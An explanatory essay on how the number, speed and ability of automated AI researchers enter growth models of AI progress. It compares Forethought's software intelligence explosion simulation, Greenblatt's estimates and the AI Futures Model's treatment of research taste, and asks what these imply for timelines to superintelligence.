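# Speed versus capability in automated AI research, and what the tradeoff means for timelines to superintelligence

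## How the number, speed and ability of researchers enter a model of progress

AI companies now use AI systems for a growing share of the research to build better ones. If the new systems are better researchers than the old ones, this creates a feedback loop. Forecasts of when superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) will arrive depend heavily on how strong people think this feedback is. A research effort can grow because more researchers join, each one works faster, or each one is better. It is far from obvious how much of one makes up for a shortage of another, and much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from this question.

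At any moment, a company has a limited amount of inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models. It can use this to run many copies of a small model, fewer copies of a larger and more able one, or fewer copies at a higher speed. Eth and Davidson estimated how many copies could be run in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. They estimated that the computing power used for one frontier training run could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of the finished model, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years if developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones.

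Copies are the AI researchers running at the same time. Serial speed is how fast one researcher thinks and works compared with a human. Ability, which many writers call capability, is how good one researcher is at research, regardless of its speed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made nearly the same distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when more are added or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. These three forms are extreme versions of serial speed, copies and ability. The collective form is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and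 a single exponent in the standard model is meant to capture how far AI research is work of that kind.

### The law of research progress

That model comes from the economics of growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more and more researchers should grow faster and faster. The industrialised economies had not behaved that way, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model that fits the record. Applied to AI software, in the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the law of progress reads:

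dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software and dA/dt is the pace at which it rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. On a simple version of that measure, based on the training time needed to match GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019), A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. R is research effort, which for now can be a headcount, and δ is a constant that fixes the units.

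The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much the pace of progress increases when more research is done at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives duplication as the reason to expect a value below 1, since people who work at the same time will sometimes find the same thing. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

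β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the pace into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is above zero, a fixed group of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as software gets better. β is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They can also use up the easy finds, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier work still helps researchers add more to A in absolute terms, but these additions shrink as a proportion of A. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

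The evidence that β is positive is strong, at least outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while output per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

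For software to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. So if research effort grows at a constant rate, software eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this ratio as r = λ/β and, following Bloom and colleagues, call it the returns to research effort. Forethought defines r more intuitively as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The two definitions agree when effort grows exponentially. With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would double the level of software twice.

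### Speed does not enter the way copies do

If a lab runs N copies, each at s times human speed, labor's contribution is better written as s·N^λ than as (s·N)^λ, which applies the exponent to speed as well and so undervalues it. The exponent is below 1 because researchers who work simultaneously cannot build on results that their colleagues have not yet produced, and some of them end up doing the same work. Making everyone faster does not add to these losses. A team of a hundred that works at ten times the speed has the same duplicated projects and dead ends as before, but gets through them in a tenth of the time, so it makes progress ten times as fast.

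If λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many copies gives 100^0.5, or ten times, the pace of progress. Ten times the speed also gives ten times the pace, because speed is outside the exponent. If it were inside, the same increase in speed would multiply the pace by only about 3.2. How extra copies compare with extra speed depends on λ, which nobody knows well. A hundredfold increase in copies multiplies the pace by about four at λ = 0.3 and by a hundred at λ = 1, while a tenfold increase in speed multiplies it by ten whatever the value of λ.

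Faster copies use more compute, so a lab with a fixed compute budget must run fewer of them. Under s·N^λ with λ = 0.5, doubling every copy's speed speeds up progress as long as each copy then uses less than four times as much compute. At λ = 1 the threshold falls to twice as much, so if compute per copy rises in proportion to speed, the lab has no reason to prefer faster copies or more of them.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes close to the strongest possible case for speed. It argues that the routine parts of machine-learning engineering, such as tuning settings and optimising code, can be divided among many agents, but that new architectures and theoretical insights come from a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Adding agents does not speed up that chain, but a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a human could complete a year's worth of human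 thought in under four days. In the law, this means that λ is near zero for the inventive part of research, while s keeps its full value. Research groups do seem to have more good ideas when they have more people, so this is a strong claim, but it can be expressed in the existing formula with an extreme value of λ.

The film comparison is also imperfect because playing a film faster speeds up everything in it, whereas a lab's experiments do not run faster when its researchers think faster. In the formula, s applies only to work that consists of thinking, and computing power for experiments is a separate input.

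Many published models don't distinguish between more researchers and faster ones. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calculate the number of AI researchers as the level of software times inference compute, divided by the compute needed to run one copy, and include a parallelization penalty of λ ≤ 1. Every software gain therefore counts as additional copies. This simplification is reasonable for studying computing power, but when λ is well below 1 it understates what the same gain could achieve if the lab used it to make each copy faster.

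### One number for research effort

Ability is harder to represent in the model. In the standard law, a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones, so someone who produces five times as much adds five to R. This assumes that enough weak researchers always equal one strong one, and most of the disagreement about copies and ability is about that assumption.

Forethought explicitly converts ability into efficiency, which it defines as research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do. In its analysis, a gain in ability "doubles" software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. It makes a similar conversion when it considers that the first fully automated researchers may need a lot of computing power. Suppose an AI must think for thousands of seconds to accomplish what a human expert does in one. Ten million such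 systems would then do the cognitive work of a few thousand experts. This arithmetic assumes that the weaker system eventually reaches the answer. If it could not manage some steps in research in any amount of time, ten million copies would be no more useful on those steps than one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for AI research on roughly these grounds, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than one of the field's leading figures.

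The assumption is somewhat reasonable for human researchers, because a larger population is more likely to include exceptionally able people. Jones quotes the seventeenth-century economist William Petty, who thought an ingenious and curious man more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred, and makes the same point about Mozarts and Newtons. Copies of one model can try different approaches, and some attempts will be better than others by chance, but the copies all have the same underlying ability, so running a million of them does not make a researcher of Newton's ability more likely. Estimates of λ or r from human research fields are therefore uncertain when applied to AI copies. They could be too high, because adding copies does not add exceptional talent, or too low, because a human field that expands quickly may take in weaker researchers than it had before.

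### Full automation and the software intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea that machines might improve themselves at an accelerating rate before any of these models existed. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

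The modern version of the claim most relevant here is narrower. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. The growth rate of A must keep rising as A rises, which is a stricter condition than fast progress. A lab that suddenly acquired a million AI researchers would see its pace jump, but that would not be an explosion if progress then slowed down again.

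Good's argument shows that there is a feedback loop, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not be strong enough to accelerate progress. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or some other input may run short. The law gives an exact condition for the first problem. Suppose AI does all the research, and the lab turns each improvement in software into more copies. The number of copies is then proportional to A, research effort contributes A^λ, and the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is greater than 1, and it falls if r is below 1, even with full automation.

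Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. In terms of the law, r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Real software would hit physical limits well before efficiency became infinite, and r would have to fall towards zero as it approached them.

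Software progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. If software takes a month to double when full automation arrives, and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The value of r is uncertain. Forethought reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, and of 0.8 for computer chess. Its own best guess for AI software was 1 to 4 after allowing for gains in ability that the efficiency data miss, and 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the growth in computing power that accompanied past software progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1, but the data on research inputs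 and outputs behind them are very imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they also see signs that the figure has been rising.

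Even a precise value of r would leave λ unknown. Historical data mostly cover the growth of software and the growth of research effort, and dividing one by the other gives only the ratio λ/β. But λ determines how much extra copies contribute relative to extra speed, and this difference can change the threshold for an explosion. If a lab takes its software gains as serial speed, labor's contribution grows in proportion to A rather than A^λ, and an explosion requires β < 1 rather than β < λ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, r is about 0.71, so a lab that uses every gain to run more copies would not get an explosion, but a lab that could use every gain for speed would, with the same hardware and ideas that are equally hard to find. No real lab could do this for long, because there are limits to how fast a model can run and experiments take time.

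## The view that enough fast copies make up for limited ability

People who hold this view still think ability matters, but they think AI researchers only about as good as human ones would be enough to start the feedback loop, because a lab could run so many of them at such high speed. Better software would then bring more copies, more speed and more ability, so the AI researchers would soon become better than human ones.

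Forethought expects that when AI can do all AI research, the AI workforce will be equivalent to millions of top human researchers. In 2025, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people did research on AI software, most of them not at the frontier. Eth and Davidson guessed that such an AI workforce might double software efficiency every month or two. At the time, it was doubling about every six months.

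*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Eth and Davidson co-wrote, gives a newer estimate based on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models, which may well be too optimistic. OpenAI would also have to take the compute away from its customers. But even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, while frontier companies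 employ only thousands.

### The loop in numbers

Such a workforce would make progress much faster at first. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on λ and β, because the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7 percent (a factor of 2^0.1). If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 7 percent (a factor of 2^(−0.1)). After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times better, the growth rate has doubled in the first case and halved in the second. Nobody can currently measure λ precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

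Chan and colleagues considered a case in which progress accelerates much more. They averaged published estimates for three subfields of AI, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, and if the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. I don't put much weight on these values, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, the opposite of stepping on toes. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers in the historical data, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

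### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated the loop in more detail in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Total labor therefore rises 900-fold. Computing power stays constant from then on. They use the standard law of progress, but research effort now combines labor (L) with experiment compute (C), the computing power used to test research ideas:

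R = L^α · C^(1−α)

They set α at 0.5, so a given increase in labor has only the square root of the effect it would have if experiments needed no compute. Other forecasters think fixed compute would slow progress much more.

The first step is to estimate how much software progress speeds up on the day the AI researchers start work. With λ = 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making them all 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes multiply it by 15.

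Davidson and Houlden compared this with several other estimates. Five AI researchers thought that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of overall progress, that implies a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When the same researchers considered each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. In another survey, researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which led to an estimate of a 21-fold speed-up. The simulation uses lower estimates, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

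One of the comparisons counts against the view that ordinary ability is enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a fivefold speed-up for AI that matches top human programmers but is worse at choosing and interpreting experiments, and a 417-fold speed-up for AI that matches the best human researcher. According to Forethought, copies of the more capable AI would be as numerous and as fast as the researchers in Forethought's own simulation, so the much larger speed-up comes from their ability.

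Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of r, the returns to software research, on Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more able models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware on which to find easy ideas, and to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse over the next few years. The simulation draws r from between 0.4 and 3.6, evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 percent of draws are above 1, which explains the roughly 60 percent chance of accelerating progress.

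The distance to the limits of software is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. If the first automated AI researchers take 10^28 operations to train, software could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They guessed that better training data, better learning algorithms, closer coordination between copies, and freedom from the physical constraints on brains could multiply efficiency by another 10^4 to 10^10. Including the uncertainty in the first step, the estimated total gain is between 10^6-fold and 10^16-fold. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range represents 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

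After each doubling of software, the simulation multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(p(1/r−1)), where p is λ times α, or 0.3 at the median. It also lowers r by a fixed amount each time, so that r reaches zero at the limit. The software intelligence explosion fits at least three years of overall AI progress into one year in 57 percent of random draws, and at least ten years in 18 percent. The 57 percent figure and the chance that progress accelerates both round to 60 percent, but they measure different things, because a large enough initial speed-up can produce three years of progress in one year even if progress is slowing down throughout.

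With every parameter at its median, an eightfold speed-up shortens the first software doubling from three months to about 11 days. The pace rises by only about 16 percent over the next three months, then falls because r has dropped below 1. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year instead of four. At the old pace, that would be six and a half years of software progress, or a little over three years of overall progress. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, software would have doubled 32 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mainly keeps the pace from collapsing as ideas get harder to find. In the calculation that gave a jump of 15, speed contributed about twice as much as numbers did.

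New models also take time to train, which could delay each round of improvement. Forethought answers that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a lab with two-month runs could cut them to a third of that length and still give the next model ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden got broadly the same result when they added retraining to their simulation and, separately, when they made automation arrive gradually.

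### Turning ability into copies

The simulation represents software with a single number, so Davidson and Houlden had to estimate how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth.

If a lab doubles its training efficiency, it can train a more able model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the gain in ability is worth about 1.2 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2. The lab can also run the new model with less compute, by a factor of √2, which is worth another half a doubling. The total is 1.7 or 2.5 doublings, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2.

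That choice has a large effect on the result. If a doubling of training efficiency counted as only one doubling of copies, and every later adjustment stayed proportionally the same, the median r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2. With a range of the same width, the chance that progress accelerates would drop from about 58 percent to about 27 percent. So the best-known argument that copies and speed could start an explosion depends on how much more capable AI systems become along the way.

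Davidson illustrates the reasoning with human researchers. Suppose that researchers one standard deviation more productive than average do the work of three times as many average researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Under the model's assumptions, each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again. A genius who makes progress ten times as fast is then between five and six standard deviations above average, and is equivalent to about 500 average researchers.

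Davidson accepts that in reality perhaps no number of average researchers could match the genius. But he argues that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions that should roughly cancel out. It treats gains in ability as extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies never stop helping. The second assumption would be absurd for actual copies, but it is more reasonable if most of the "copies" are really gains in ability and those gains keep helping as much as before. Davidson expects most of the progress in a software intelligence explosion to come from better researchers rather than more or faster ones.

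This is a fair answer for small steps within the human range, where a lab can compare slightly better researchers with average ones and measure how much the difference matters. The conversion is weakest above the best humans, where there is nothing to measure and the size of each step is an extrapolation. It could overstate or understate the value of greater ability. A reader suggested to Davidson that each new AI, as the most intelligent researcher so far, would find many ideas that were easy for it but nearly impossible for everyone before it, so returns to ability would be higher above the human range than within it. The existing survey compares the best researcher with the median, but Davidson thought that comparing the very best with the tenth best might show a similar effect.

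His own cross-check pointed in the other direction. The simulation's median values imply that ten times the effective training compute makes researchers progress four times as fast. A calculation from survey answers gave a factor of only 2.2, though part of the gap may be because that calculation counts some of the gain as extra copies and speed. Chan and colleagues also call it potentially questionable to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in ability. They don't know how a single measure of software should weigh ability against efficiency.

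### What a million-fold gain would buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety there, estimated the gains in number of copies, speed, and capability separately. He guessed that once AI has fully automated AI research, each tenfold gain in effective compute could give a lab three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, along with a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession. That improvement is like moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best or, for a system that is already the best, becoming the best across twenty Earths.

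Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year after full automation was a million-fold gain, which is six of these steps. Together they give about 1,000 times as many copies, four times the speed, and a 100-million-fold improvement in rank. In Greenblatt's example, a lab starts with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth best human AI researcher. It ends the year with 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, all far better than any human.

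Greenblatt thinks ranking AIs against humans understates progress above the human range. In Go, the best AI that developers could now build would probably beat the best human from a billion Earths, although it is only a few factors of ten in effective compute beyond the first systems to beat human champions. If ability is instead measured in standard deviations, at about 1.2 for each tenfold gain, six such gains add about seven standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so the AI would be further above the best human than the best human is above the median.

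The evidence for this rate is thin. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on competitive programming and mathematics. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests a higher rate, of two to six standard deviations per tenfold gain. Even if the rate is right, being six standard deviations better than the best human may not be very useful in some fields, because returns to ability could fall steeply just beyond the observed range.

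Forethought used Greenblatt's estimate to describe where its own simulation might lead after six years' worth of progress. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers at 30 times human speed could end up with 30 million at 120 times human speed. Each would be further above a top human expert than a top expert is above a median one, by a factor of about three. Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper derives this factor by assuming that the median technical employee of a frontier AI company is the 1,000th best in the world. Going from median to top is then a 1,000-fold improvement in rank, and a 100-million-fold improvement is equivalent to 2.7 successive improvements of that size.

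Greenblatt thinks a lab would gain little by putting everything into ability instead. Many advances make models cheaper or faster without making them more able, and a lab that ignored these would get perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations of ability from each tenfold gain instead of 1.2. Over six such gains, it would give up a thousandfold increase in copies and a fourfold increase in speed for about one extra standard deviation. On these numbers, copies, speed and ability mostly increase together, so a lab rarely has to choose between them.

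### Three imaginary companies

The simulation depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which nobody has observed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate it by asking what would happen if researchers became slower and fewer instead. They imagine three companies that use the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

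| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Like a frontier AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

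NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research, and its fifty years stand for one calendar year at fifty times human speed. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with a fifth as many staff, who work fifty times more slowly and are no better than the median.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least about as much, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would progress much more slowly than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster, has to explain why adding speed and researchers would stop helping much at just the levels human researchers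 have now.

Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. One reader objected that a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over and would be harder to manage as their number grew, so a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt agreed that losses from parallel work could be severe, but pointed out that the AI researchers would also be fifty times as fast. With an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest value Greenblatt had come across, having fifty times as many workers is equivalent to making them 50^0.4, or about five, times as fast, while the fifty-fold increase in speed is not discounted. In Forethought's formula with α = 0.5, speed then multiplies the pace of progress by about 7 and the extra workers multiply it by about 2.2, for a combined factor of about 15, not counting any gains from better researchers.

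Only part of the fifty-fold speed comes from faster thinking. Redwood Research estimates a factor of 5 from thinking speed, 3 from working around the clock, 2 from better coordination, and 2 from passing easier work to cheaper and faster models. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. Only thinking speed and longer hours clearly belong outside the parallelization exponent, λ, and together they give a factor of 15. A 15-fold speedup is still worth three times as much as fifty times the workers if λ is 0.4, but the two are equal if λ is about 0.7.

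### Is the comparison symmetrical?

The thought experiment works only if improving the workforce helps about as much as degrading it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland tried to correct for the most obvious problem, that each extra worker adds less as a company grows. They made SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's fifty times larger. The two changes have effects of about equal size if the exponent on staff size is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

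They didn't fully correct for some other differences. People need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so a week of work probably achieves less than a fiftieth of what a year does. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, and notes that fifty years might achieve more than fifty times as much as one year. The changes in researcher quality may also be unequal. SlowCorp loses all its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp gains many more excellent researchers but none better than NormalCorp's best. If a few exceptional people make most of the important decisions, SlowCorp's loss matters more than AutomatedCorp's gain.

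An economist might object that NormalCorp has already found a sensible balance between staff and computing power. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that this applies to AI research, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without labor or compute becoming useless. Companies also didn't choose the speed of today's staff, because they can't hire much faster human researchers at any price. One reply was that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs, whose number did not grow in the same way.

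Greenblatt's more general defence is to imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. They would see the move from their normal company to an automated one much as we see the move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. We should expect similar gains unless we have a particular reason to think that returns run out at human speed and not at theirs. This is a good argument against assuming that human speed is special, but it doesn't show that returns stay constant over another factor of fifty. Greenblatt accepts that experiments or a detailed understanding of AI research could show that they don't.

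Another reader objected to the starting intuition about SlowCorp. The company would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and present methods would give them no sensible way to use so many in a week, because those methods developed around the staff and computing power that companies actually have. If researchers had always been this slow and scarce, they would have automated much more of the routine work long ago and designed training runs that finish in a day. Such a company would still progress more slowly than today's, but it is hard to guess by how much. I find this the most damaging objection, because the tenfold guess comes from picturing SlowCorp struggling, and much of that struggle may come from suddenly having to work with tools made for a larger, faster staff. AutomatedCorp could have a similar problem at first, with far more researchers than its methods were designed for.

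Greenblatt and Lifland also assume in their thought experiment that the company has already solved a possible problem with copies. Copies of one model think alike and may all miss the same idea, so a team of them could be worse than a human team even if each copy is as good as any individual human.

A related objection was that the hardest part of research is looking at a problem in a new way, and that current training methods do little to develop this skill. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers are, by premise, as good as the best humans, so they should find research no harder than people do. But he conceded that the first AI systems to fully automate AI research might not fit the premise. They could be less flexible than human researchers and worse at noticing patterns, but compensate with speed, wide knowledge and superhuman skill at particular tasks. It would then matter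 how hard it is for them to find improvements that remove these weaknesses.

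## The view that research judgment sets the pace

Forethought measures gains in ability by converting them into extra copies. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit and models ability separately. In its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 and revised several times during 2026, coding labor and computing power determine how many experiments a lab can run, and research taste determines how much the lab gains from each one. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The modellers, who include Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, expect better taste to be the main cause of any software intelligence explosion.

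### From coding labor to experiments

As effective compute (training compute times the level of software) grows, AI can do more of the coding. The automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve. The modellers set its upper limit at 105 percent instead of 100, so AI can do every coding task once effective compute is high enough, rather than always leaving a few to people. AI also keeps getting more efficient at the tasks it can already do.

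The lab divides its engineers and inference compute among the tasks in whatever way gets the most coding done. If G is the total human and AI work on one task, the lab's coding labor is

L = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

The negative exponents mean that extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the tasks at negligible cost. The engineers can then move to the other 20 percent, so each of those tasks gets five times as much work as before, and L rises about 11-fold. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks, L rises 1,000-fold.

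Thomas Kwa built a much simpler version of the model for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that work on one task cannot make up at all for missing work on another, and the same two examples give increases of 5-fold and 100-fold.

The AI Futures Model then applies a parallelization exponent of about 0.5, so an 11-fold increase in coding labor is worth only about 3.3. The last step is to combine labor with experiment compute (C):

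X = (w·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−w)·(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the lab can build and run experiments. C, L and X all equal 1 at the start, w is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If ρ were zero, the formula would take the Cobb-Douglas form that Forethought uses, and more labor would always raise throughput. The modellers' median estimate of ρ is −0.155. When ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term, so throughput cannot rise above w^(1/ρ) unless the lab gets more compute.

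The height of this ceiling is very uncertain. The modellers' 90 percent range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201. With ρ at its median and compute fixed, the formula gives these increases in throughput:

| Ceiling | 100 times the coding labor | 1,000,000 times the coding labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 201 | 3.3 | 19 |

With a ceiling of 10, automating 80 percent of coding would raise throughput by only about 40 percent.

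Kwa asked Lifland why the model did not use Cobb-Douglas. The answer was roughly that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which seemed implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, since a lab with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. Kwa also argued that the choice hardly matters, because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the relevant period. That is true of the METR version, where automation never quite reaches 100 percent, but the modellers replied that it is not true of theirs.

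### What better taste is worth

Research effort is throughput multiplied by taste (T), and it enters the law of progress from the first section:

dA/dt = T · X · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ does not appear here because the model has already applied it to coding labor. Research taste has no such exponent and is not limited by a fixed supply of compute, so doubling taste doubles the pace of progress.

The modellers set the median human researcher's taste at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. A lab that replaced median researchers with researchers this good would progress 3.7 times as fast with the same number of experiments. With a ceiling of 10, it would need about 200,000 times as much coding labor to get the same gain.

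AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The December median values imply about 1.4, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 for ability in general. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. If three standard deviations multiply it by 3.7, six multiply it by 3.7², or about 14, and nine by 3.7³, or about 50. An AI that matched the best human researchers, at three standard deviations, would need between four and five more tenfold increases in effective compute to reach nine.

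The evidence for a constant factor is limited to the human range. In a survey with 12 respondents, a standard deviation near the top of that range was worth about as much as the average one between the median and the top. This is reasonable support for the factor of 3.7, although the sample is tiny. It doesn't show whether the factor still holds nine standard deviations above the median, because even the best of eight billion people would be only a little over six above it. Perhaps a few excellent choices capture most of what good judgment can add, and anything beyond them is worth little. The modellers include an upper limit on taste, which slows its growth well above the human range, but they had to guess where the limit lies.

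One reader of the model objected that researchers acquire taste from experience with experiments, and that some of it goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI with excellent judgment about today's training methods might have to run many experiments before its judgment about the next generation was equally good. Taste would then depend partly on throughput, so a shortage of compute would both limit a lab's experiments and slow the improvement of its AI's judgment. Kwa pointed out that better judgment might also raise throughput, because a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute.

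Taste can sustain an explosion by itself if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If throughput stays constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m > β. This is equivalent to the condition λ > β for a lab that turns its software gains into copies, except that judgment improves instead of the number of researchers increasing. The modellers call this case a taste-only singularity.

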